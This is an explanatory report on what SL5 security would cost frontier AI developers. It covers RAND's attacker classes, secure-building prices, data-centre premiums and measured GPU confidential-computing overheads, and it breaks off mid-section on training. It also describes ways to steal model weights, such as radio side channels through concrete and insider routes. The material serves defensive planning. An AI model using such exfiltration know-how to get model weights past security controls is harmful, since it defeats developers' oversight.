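# What defence-grade security would cost frontier AI developers in money, compute and research speed

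## What is protected, from whom, and what counts as a cost

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their most valuable property is files and know-how, which a thief can copy without removing anything. In recent years security researchers have tried to work out what it would take to keep that property from the intelligence services of major states, and some want developers to start building the necessary defences now. The defences include guarded buildings, isolated computers and background checks on staff, and they slow daily research considerably. A company that adopts them bears the expense and the delay, possibly while its rivals do not.

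### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the list can run the model. Large models have billions of weights, and two security researchers told SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that they can even have trillions.

Weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief also needs the architecture, the design that fixes how the weights combine, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the model runs on the thief's own machines, the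 developer can no longer monitor it. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Lisa Thiergart points out in the talk *Security* (2025), speaking as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft by a state that trails in AI could wipe out years of another country's technological advantage.

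Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods that make models cheaper or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, includes new architectures and training recipes, ways of cleaning data at scale, cheap techniques that raise a finished model's abilities, and ways to make a model run faster. A state with the chips, data and engineers to apply stolen methods can improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it one working model.

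Weights and secrets need different kinds of protection. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a firm can confine them to a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. A secret may be only a few lines of code or a casual remark, and it exists at once in program files, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who use it. In 2024 RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to steal secrets, including coaxing an employee into talking, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and hiring away people who know the secrets. Protecting weights therefore mostly means securing data centres and the software around the model, while protecting secrets means changing how researchers work, talk and travel. A firm may sensibly choose a high security level for one and a low level for the other, so a cost estimate for SL5 means little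 unless it specifies which asset it covers.

### Five levels and five attackers

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) for defending against each class. The levels are cumulative, so a firm at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of what the level adds |
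|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Copy-resistant access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
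| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing (hardware that shields data during processing), four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation for stored weights, protection equivalent to Top Secret rules, eight layers |

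The largest jump in attacker capability is from SL4 to SL5, where the attacker's staff grows tenfold and its budget a hundredfold. Its experts also have techniques years ahead of anything public, as well as infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. Even the strongest states mount only a handful of such operations, but RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can run SL4-class operations more than a hundred times a year. SL4 is therefore the level that addresses a state's routine operations.

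The $1 billion figure is part of a definition, not the observed cost of an operation. RAND offers some reference points for the general scale of state hacking, such as a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. RAND also cautions against reasoning from what an attack would cost from scratch, because states reuse tools they have already paid for and one more operation costs them much less.

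RAND gives its weakest assurance for its most expensive level. It says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND's experts also disagreed about how much protection the upper levels add. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, which would make SL4 and SL5 mostly waste. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case a developer could pay for SL5 and still lose its weights to the attacker that SL5 is meant to stop.

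### What "defence-grade" borrows from government

Nobody has officially defined "defence-grade" security for AI companies. In practice, the phrase refers to a few practices of agencies that handle secret intelligence. They work in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which are rooms or buildings that meet detailed US rules on walls, alarms, entry, soundproofing and the stray electronic signals a spy can use to reconstruct what a computer is doing. They keep sensitive networks behind an air gap, with no outside connection. They vet staff before granting access and keep checking them afterwards. For the most sensitive material, they apply a two-person rule, so nobody handles it alone.

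*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March draft published by the SL5 Task Force, includes all of these and adopts RAND's SL5 attacker. It calls for an air-gapped network, with a further enclave inside for the weights and a cap on outgoing data. It also applies part of the SCIF rules and sorts staff into five tiers of vetting. Unescorted entry to the protected zone requires the highest tier and a second person.

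The draft adopts only part of government practice. A company's own security chief certifies the building, which a government would normally do, and the company's own vetting replaces a state clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be thorough enough. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said she did not expect all government practice to transfer to AI companies, because US clearances take too long, a very large share of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would move to a remote site. She also thought that extreme compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the information their task needs, would reduce productivity too much.

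Costs from defence programmes are therefore a rough guide at best. Even for buildings, how much of the SCIF rulebook applies under the draft depends on whether a firm wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic secrets.

### Where developers stand now

A developer already at SL3 has less left to buy than one at SL2, but developers' current levels are poorly known because companies do not publish them. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog assessment, places them at roughly SL3, a standard meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos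 Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission falls well short of copying its weights, but the case shows that outsiders can get in through a supplier even when the developer's own access is secure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient", but it is describing the handling of AI risks in general, so this is only a loose guide to security. The public record of thefts does not settle how secure developers are either. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND still counted at least one known leak of a leading model by 2024, arguably two, and press reports pointed to Meta and Mistral.

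RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force expects, in its mission statement *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that developers on their present path will not reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research. The draft standard is mainly designed for that point, because a model that speeds up its owner's research may then be worth more used inside the company than sold.

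### Five kinds of cost

Spending on security takes several forms, and they do not add up neatly.

| Kind of cost | What it covers | Unit | When the firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Secure buildings, shielding, separate networks | Dollars | Mostly once, in advance |
| Yearly running cost | Guards, vetting, monitoring, inspections, upkeep | Dollars a year | Every year, beginning before SL5 is switched on |
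| Compute overhead | Computing capacity that security uses up or leaves idle | Per cent of capacity | As long as the controls run |
| Engineering time | Staff work on designing, building and maintaining controls | Person-years | Heavily at first, then less |
| Research slowdown | The drop in research pace against the same firm without the controls | Per cent of pace | As long as the controls run |

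The simplest way to compare one-off and recurring costs is to spread the one-off sum over the years of use. For example, a hypothetical $300 million building that lasts ten years adds $30 million a year, ignoring interest. Some purchases also recur. At the fourth level for secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want firms to replace hardware at short, fixed intervals, which would make it a recurring cost.

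The percentages measure lost compute and research speed rather than spending. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a firm has 100,000 chips and a compute overhead of 5 per cent. It can use 95,000 of them, and must own about 105,300 to have 100,000 usable. The firm can buy the extra chips if they are for sale, but a research slowdown is harder to make up with money. A firm that works 10 per cent more slowly completes 10.8 months of research in a year, so after one year it is 1.2 months behind where it would have been, and after two years it is 2.4 months behind.

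Some losses can easily be counted twice. If a firm does not replace the chips it loses to security, its researchers run fewer experiments, so the same loss appears as both compute overhead and research slowdown. The same happens with engineering time when a company moves its researchers onto security work instead of hiring. A total should count each loss once, either as the money needed to make up for it or as the delay it causes. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer at SL5 could still serve a model to outside users at all, and sales lost that way would be in addition to the five kinds of cost.

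### Being ready for SL5 and operating at it

Much of the public discussion is about SL5 readiness, which falls short of SL5 itself. A firm is ready when it has built the parts with long lead times, so that it can switch on the whole system within months if it decides to. Proponents call this "optionality". The draft standard sets a target of readiness by 2028 or 2029 and activation within six months of a decision, while the target in the mission statement is activation within three to six months. No developer has publicly tested either activation target.

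The two are separated because some measures cannot be hurried. Secure buildings need specialised construction and accreditation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the most demanding ones to take years. Vetting programmes and checks on hardware suppliers also have to be set up before a firm can rely on them. Chip makers take years to add security features, so a developer that wants to influence those features has to make its requests while the chip is still being designed.

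Readiness for SL5 mainly requires construction and engineering time, plus the upkeep of half-used buildings and a vetting staff. Most of the compute overhead and research slowdown begin only when a company starts operating at SL5, and a company could pay for readiness without ever doing so. Estimates for readiness and for operation therefore cover different things, and a board can learn little from a modest price for readiness about how a year at SL5 would affect its research.

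### How far to trust the numbers

Most published figures on this subject are judgements. RAND based its 2024 levels on interviews with 32 experts and described its scores for attackers' abilities as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a strict average. The 2026 work on secrets drew on 20 workshop participants, ten of whom took part remotely and in their own time. Only one had expertise in AI research and most came from security, so the group was better placed to judge how a spy gets in than how much a laboratory slows down when its researchers can no longer talk freely. The burden of each level is described in words, not numbers: minimal at the first two, noticeable at the third, and enough at the fourth and fifth to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate".

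According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the same experts disagreed about whether the benefit of costly measures was worth the expense in a particular company, and they had no measurements to settle the question. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it was expensive.

The rest of this report describes figures as measured, estimated or illustrative. Measured figures are recorded quantities, such as those in a hardware benchmark, a budget or a set of accounts. Estimated figures are judgements by a person or panel, however expert, and include forecasts and survey averages. Illustrative figures come from arithmetic on assumed inputs, which shows how quantities relate but is not evidence of their size. The SL5 attacker's $1 billion is an estimate, and the 1.2 months of delay above is illustrative.

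## Secure buildings and the cost of defence-style programmes

Construction is the easiest of the five costs to estimate, because governments have paid for secure rooms for decades and some of the prices are public. But an AI data centre is not much like an intelligence agency's office, so the office's price per square foot can be a very poor guide to the data centre's.

### What an SL5 site adds to an ordinary data centre

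The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues divides a site into Red Zones, where people or machines can reach protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Most of the extra building work goes into the Red Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form one continuous barrier, soundproofed so that nobody can listen from outside. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Pipes, ducts and cables must pass through the barrier without leaving gaps, which takes much more work in a data centre than in an office because every rack needs heavy power and cooling.

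The barrier also has to stop radio waves, because an attacker who has tampered with a computer can make it transmit on purpose. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of such leaks by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. At that rate, for example, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about 65 days to leak. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around Red Zones, a dedicated power supply that leaks no information through the mains, and wired equipment only. Machines that handle weights directly also go into shielded racks.

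People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is in the open, and 15 if staff lock it in approved containers whenever the room is empty. Servers that run a protected model day and night look more like the open case, so an SL5 site would probably need guards on the premises. Weight-enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is already encrypted. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

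Researchers need Red Zones too. The draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco, but holds them to the same rules. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, a property-news article, reports that staff in US SCIFs hand over phones and smartwatches at the door and spend the day in windowless rooms. New plumbing rules are also pushing some kitchens and bathrooms outside the secure area.

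Ordinary data centres have little of the shielding. A gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of stray signals outside classified settings. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres, and argues that security costs less when it is designed in from the start than when it is added later. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is only a first public draft with basic recommendations. A company that orders a building now therefore has no finished standard to follow, and may have to pay for changes if the final rules differ from what it built.

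### What secure rooms cost

*Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), in the trade magazine Area Development, puts the average cost of a SCIF, a secure government room, at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Bisnow reports that construction often exceeds $500 per square foot. Both figures are estimates, and neither source explains its method. TrueLook, a construction-technology vendor, gives $600 to $1,100 per square foot for a standard data centre. By these estimates, a SCIF costs about as much per square foot as a data centre with no special protection. A developer still needs to know how much the security features add.

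The most detailed public source on the cost of secure buildings is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a worksheet for budget planners that expired in 2014. It starts from the cost per square foot of an ordinary office building and adds a percentage for each feature. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more in the United States, construction features add 70 per cent without radio shielding and 140 per cent with it. Security labour, which includes a team that watches the builders at work, adds another 80 to 130 per cent. Together, these add 150 to 270 per cent to the ordinary cost per square foot.

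In the worksheet's example, a 43,400-square-foot army headquarters costs about $7.0 million. Turning 7,500 square feet of it, about a sixth of the floor area, into a SCIF adds $3.2 million, more than half of which pays for security labour. These figures are planning estimates that the Corps expected each project to refine, not records of actual spending.

The same percentages probably would not hold for a data centre, because much of its cost lies in electrical and cooling equipment, which shielded walls do not make more expensive. Floor area is a better basis. Suppose a site drawing one gigawatt, about the power of a million American homes, has 4 million square feet of Red Zone. At Area Development's prices, that much secure space costs $1.4 billion to $4 billion. Applying the Corps's percentages to the office cost of $252 per square foot in its example gives an added cost of $1.5 billion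 to $2.7 billion in 2012 prices. Both ranges are illustrative. The first overstates the added cost because a SCIF's full price includes the plain room that the developer would have built anyway, while the second understates it because it leaves out more than a decade of inflation.

The rules have also become stricter since 2012. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes the 2025 revision of the US requirements as the largest in 15 years, with significant changes to counter radio and electromagnetic threats. According to Area Development, some owners will have to strip a SCIF back to its shell to comply. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield notes that a May 2026 memo dropped the requirement for formal compliance plans, but SCIFs must still meet the standards. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may require an updated SCIF rulebook and extra rules for AI data centres,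 so today's SCIF price may be too low an estimate.

The MIRI survey roughly estimates that the parts needed to enclose and monitor a group of eight racks cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The manufacturer Foxconn expects up to 3,557 racks in a one-gigawatt site, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, and the parts for that many racks would cost only $16 million to $67 million.

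That is almost certainly too low for SL5. The survey is about inspectors who check whether a country is keeping an AI treaty. They can tolerate a small leak and need to catch a cheat only once, whereas a developer at SL5 has to stop every theft. The prices assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide, but manufacturers still make the costly power filters mostly to order and by hand. The estimate also came from a three-week research sprint. Even under the looser standard, the survey's author expects guarding and inspection to matter more than the enclosures. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices would ruin or disassemble tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time.

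### The "tens of billions" estimate

The figure on record for complete SL5 data centres comes from a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It recommends three stages. US agencies would first study feasibility, including whether they could convert existing government or commercial buildings. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would then back small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. The pilots would test the technology, train staff and host sensitive government work. Developers could also move a model there if it proved, after training, too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data centre.

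Full-scale construction would then cost "tens of billions in funding". The government would own the sites and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The figure is for this last stage, and no itemised budget supports it. The proposal does not specify the number of sites, their power or whether the sum includes chips. The omission about chips matters most, because a large AI data centre with no special security already costs tens of billions of dollars. The figure is consistent with security adding almost nothing to the price or doubling it. A finance ministry could use it to budget roughly for a national programme, but it is almost no help to a developer estimating what SL5 would add to the cost of its next building.

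The pilot stage may now be feasible. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that builders can make SL5 sites today with proven technology if the sites only run finished models. Part of the trade-off is that such a site is less useful, with limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use. RAND proposes detailed design and prototyping next, which could also produce a real budget.

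### A worked example for one gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and electrical and cooling equipment, the building shell, labour and land make up the other $14 billion. The table applies a security premium only to the $14 billion and spreads it over a hypothetical 15 years of use, without counting interest. The premiums are assumptions, so the results are illustrative.

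| Premium on the building | Added cost | Total for one gigawatt | Rise in total cost | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $44.0 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | $45.4 billion | 3.2% | $93 million |
| 30% | $4.2 billion | $48.2 billion | 9.5% | $280 million |
| 100% | $14.0 billion | $58.0 billion | 31.8% | $933 million |

The floor-area estimate above, $1.4 billion to $4 billion, falls between the 10 and 30 per cent rows. The 100 per cent row would fit a site that also needed custom-designed cooling and power systems, or one that the owner had to rebuild after opening.

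Estimates of what a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs vary widely, but the part that is not computing hardware varies less. The investment firm Bernstein estimates about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein attributes $2.5 million of the $5.9 million cost per rack to physical infrastructure, which implies $14.8 billion per gigawatt. Foxconn's chairman gives a total of up to $47 billion, with racks at about $9.1 million each, which leaves $14.6 billion for everything else. The close match is partly luck, since these sources may not all define a gigawatt in the same way. Nvidia's estimate of the total is higher, at $50 billion to $60 billion. If the difference is mostly in chips, a given premium for a secure building is an even smaller share of the total.

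However, leaving chips out of the premium understates the cost of security. Every 1 per cent that security adds to $30 billion of hardware costs $300 million, as much as a 2 per cent premium on the building. The MIRI survey describes one measure that could add to hardware costs, which is to convert every optical signal to an electrical one and back at the enclosure's edge so that an attacker cannot hide data in the light itself. For the largest training jobs, the survey estimates that the extra components would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers. On Epoch AI's figures, that could be $300 million to $2.7 billion per gigawatt, which is comparable to the whole cost of the secure walls. Computing capacity lost to encryption and isolation would be an additional cost.

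### Set against what the industry spends

These sums are small compared with current investment. Arnold (2026), of the research firm BloombergNEF, expects the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to make close to $750 billion in capital spending this year, up from a little under $450 billion last year. The 30 per cent premium on one gigawatt is 0.6 per cent of that total, and the 100 per cent premium is 1.9 per cent. An operator with a hypothetical annual budget of $200 billion would spend 2 per cent of it on the 30 per cent premium.

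Whether a developer can afford defence-grade buildings depends heavily on how many it has to protect. Arnold counts more than 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. Much of that has nothing to do with frontier AI, but a 30 per cent premium on all of it would cost about $97 billion, and a 100 per cent premium $322 billion. A developer that keeps its most valuable models at one guarded site would pay much less than one that serves the same models to customers from a dozen sites.

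Operators also lack spare cash for this. In a June 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Any further billion would have to come from borrowing, reserves or some other project. Developers that do not own their data centres have a different problem, because a landlord has less reason to pay for shielding that only one tenant wants. Anthropic's New Carlisle site, for example, is a joint one with Amazon.

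### Is money the smaller part of the burden?

A hypothetical developer that spends $20 billion a year on research, including staff and computing, provides a test of the claim. It pays the 30 per cent premium on a one-gigawatt site, which comes to $280 million a year. It also keeps 40 guards on duty around the clock, which takes roughly 200 employees at $150,000 each, or $30 million a year. Security therefore costs $310 million a year, or about 1.6 per cent of the research budget, and a research slowdown above that percentage would waste more money than the walls and guards cost. With the 100 per cent premium, the threshold rises to 4.8 per cent. Charging 8 per cent interest on the construction money raises the two thresholds to about 2.6 and 8.3 per cent.

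These thresholds are low. Thiergart expects strict compartmentalisation to bring "prohibitive productivity costs", a judgement rather than a measurement, but the phrase implies a loss well above 2 per cent. For a developer with one protected site, the building therefore probably costs less than the slowdown. This would not hold if the firm had to rebuild many sites or could work at SL5 with almost no slowdown.

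Delay adds a cost that a construction budget does not include. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (June 2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over 5 per cent of its value. At the same rate, a gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, which is above the 30 per cent construction premium. SCIF accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, and Area Development warns that this could double. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracks took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, so slow accreditation could add a large fraction to the schedule of a fast project. Under the draft standard, the company certifies its own building and does not have to wait for the government. Inspections could also run while the owner waits for a grid connection, in which case the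 delay might cost nothing.

There may not be enough specialist builders either. Bisnow cites a 2024 Polaris Market Research estimate of $4.1 billion for the world SCIF market. The hypothetical 4 million square feet of Red Zone would cost between a third and nearly all of that. Area Development already expected the 2025 rules to strain supplies of vault doors and specialised hardware, and to make firms compete for labour and consultants. Even a developer with unlimited money could have to wait for doors or outbid defence contractors for them.

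Governments may therefore be able to help more by easing building rules than by giving money. Thiergart suggested in 2025 that the US could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a given security level. Carnegie's model supports the exemptions, because in it energy prices are secondary and the time needed to get power is decisive. If a secure site could open a year earlier than an ordinary one, the gain would more than cover a 30 per cent premium, based on Carnegie's figures.

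Lost flexibility is the hardest cost to put in dollars. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) uses a method from safety engineering to design a data centre around the losses it must prevent. The resulting design tolerates delays, runs intermittently, has fixed software and no networking, restricts what goes in and keeps very few people on site. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside", though they thought designers could balance security against usability. The premiums in the table assume that a protected building can still do the work of an ordinary one. If Comer and Young are right, a building that can stop state attackers will be good at only one task, and the developer will need another building for everything else.

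## Compute lost to encryption and isolation

Security measures also reduce the usable capacity of chips inside a secure building. Encryption takes time whenever data enters or leaves a chip, and isolation prevents the rest of the company from using the cluster's idle machines. Researchers have measured the encryption loss on Nvidia chips, mostly within a single server. Public measurements of the isolation loss are hard to find, so the figures for it below are illustrative.

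### The path of data through a protected chip

An AI chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), is plugged into an ordinary computer called the host, which sends it data and commands and collects the results. Without special protection, anyone who controls the host can read the weights as they pass through. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The alternative, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, can take up to 10,000 times as long, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

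Thiergart and colleagues set out a strict order of steps for chips at SL5. Data reaches the chip encrypted. The chip removes the host's access to the part of its memory where it will work, and only then decrypts the data. It computes on the decrypted data, encrypts the results, and restores the host's access only after the encryption is complete. If the data goes to another chip instead, the sending chip encrypts it before it enters the cable and the receiving chip decrypts it.

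Nvidia's current chips work similarly but rely more on the host's main processor. The processor runs a protected virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. Before any work starts, an outside party verifies that the chip and the virtual machine are running approved software, and the chip releases its encryption keys only after that check. Encrypted data then travels between the processor and the chip through a staging area in shared memory. On servers with several chips, traffic over the NVLink connections between them is also encrypted.

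### Where the time goes

The arithmetic inside the chip runs at nearly full speed, and almost all the delay comes from moving data into and out of the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It compares each workload with and without protection on the same server, which had eight Blackwell B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing firm, but they publish their configurations in detail and report bad results alongside good ones.

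Copying data between host and chip slows down the most. Large copies reached about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, against 51.6 without protection. A single processor core does the encryption for each chip, and adding more threads did not help. At these speeds, loading 150 gigabytes of weights would take 15 or 43 seconds, compared with 3 seconds without protection. A research team that tests dozens of model versions a day might notice the delay, but a company that loads a model once and runs it for a week will not.

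Protection also adds a smaller delay to every command the host sends to the chip. Each command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without, and about 31 on a server with all eight chips in protected mode. Generating text takes many commands per token. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that issued 181 commands per step, and protection lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the commands into one package that the chip could replay by itself, the step took 2.6 milliseconds with protection and 2.5 without.

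Encryption cuts the bandwidth between chips by 10 to 18 per cent. It affects very small messages more, raising their typical delay from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Small workloads that move a lot of data lose the most because many of these delays are fixed. Suppose protection adds 2 milliseconds to every step. If the step contains 5 milliseconds of computing, the chip loses 29 per cent of its output, but if it contains 50 milliseconds, the loss is 4 per cent. Larger batches (more requests handled at once), longer texts and bigger models all reduce the percentage lost because they lengthen the computing part. The loss of bandwidth between chips grows with the traffic, so larger batches do not reduce it in the same way.

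### One chip running a finished model

Some researchers report overhead as the share of unprotected output lost. Others report how much faster the unprotected machine is, which gives a larger number for the same result. The table uses the share lost throughout, because developers need it to work out how much capacity is left.

The oldest of these measurements are from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, in which Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the H100 and H200, chips from the generation before Blackwell. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented an H100 from Google's cloud. All the figures in the table are measured, though those from Wang and colleagues had to be converted to the common basis.

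| Chip | Model and size in weights | Load | Output lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One request at a time; best batch | 6.9%; 3.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| H100 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion, compressed | Same | About 0 | Zhu and colleagues |
| H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Same | 8.8%; 7.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| H200 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion, compressed | Same | 2.3%; 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
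| H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 10 requests a second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| B200 | Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 1.7% to 2.8% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, patched software | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |

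The loss varies more with the software than with the chip. On the same B200 hardware it runs from under 1 per cent to 39 per cent. Standard serving software starts the chip on its next step while the host is still collecting the previous token. In protected mode the chip must wait for that copy to finish, and in the worst case the share of time it was busy fell from 74 to 57 per cent. The patched version gives the copying to a separate worker so the chip can carry on. A developer with good engineers can probably get close to the low figures, but one that switches on protection without further work should expect the high ones.

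The evidence that larger models lose less is weaker. Zhu and colleagues found almost no loss on the 70-billion-parameter model, but their setup produced only about 2.5 tokens a second on the H100, slow enough to mask nearly any delay. Wang and colleagues found that the larger model lost more. That model activates only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it may do less computing per step than the 7-billion-parameter one, but they did not trace the cause. The evidence is stronger that the loss shrinks as batches and inputs grow. Chrapek and colleagues found this on the H100, where throughput fell by 4 to 8 per cent, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reproduces the pattern on the H200.

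Average output also understates how much spare capacity a service needs. Wang and colleagues found that, at a fixed load, requests took 21 to 27 per cent longer on average with protection on. When running the Qwen model, the protected chip stopped improving at about 32 simultaneous requests, and the unprotected one at about 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity as a starting point for similar single-chip services.

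The worst single-chip results come from swapping models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 while repeatedly loading and unloading different models. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent. Each swap sends a whole model through the slow encrypted path between host and chip. An AI company's research cluster may resemble this test more than it resembles a steady customer service, because researchers compare many versions of a model.

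Evidence from other manufacturers is thinner. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel server processors, with no GPU, and lost 5 to 11 per cent of throughput on a single processor. When they spread the model over two processors, one form of protection reduced throughput by 12 to 24 per cent, partly because the processors had to encrypt everything they sent each other. Some of the loss comes from running inside a virtual machine, which many cloud customers already do. Frontier developers do not train on such processors, so these figures mainly confirm that the slowdown arises in the links between chips.

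### Several chips sharing a model

Frontier models are too large for one chip, so they are split across several chips that must constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s. The model has 229 billion weights and uses 6 billion of them for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, they measured a loss of 2.8 per cent in one set of five repeats and 3.6 per cent in another.

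The loss depends considerably on the length of the answer, because chips exchange much more data while reading the prompt than while writing the answer. With the same prompts and answers of 256 tokens, the loss was 14.4 per cent. AI agents that write long programs should therefore lose little compute, while a safety monitor that reads a transcript and returns a one-word verdict probably has a loss near the high end. Most of these figures come from single runs, which varied by about 2 percentage points.

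A developer can also lower the loss by dividing the model differently. One method splits the arithmetic of every layer among the chips, which then have to combine their partial answers. Four chips working partly this way lost 9 per cent with 4,000-token prompts and 14.5 per cent with 32,000-token prompts. Another method puts the model's specialised parts ("experts") on different chips, which avoids much of that traffic. Eight chips running a 397-billion-weight model this way lost 11 per cent with short prompts but only 2 per cent with long ones. Using fewer chips per copy also helps. On MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s produced 94 per cent of the output of eight and lost only 1.5 per cent to protection, so two copies on four chips each would produce much more output than one copy on eight.

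### Why training looks so much worse

The highest published overheads are for training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the common method in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each round, the chips average their corrections to keep the copies identical. On four chips, a protected round took 8.68 times as long as an unprotected one on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, an old language model that is small by current standards. On eight chips, the average rose to 16 times.

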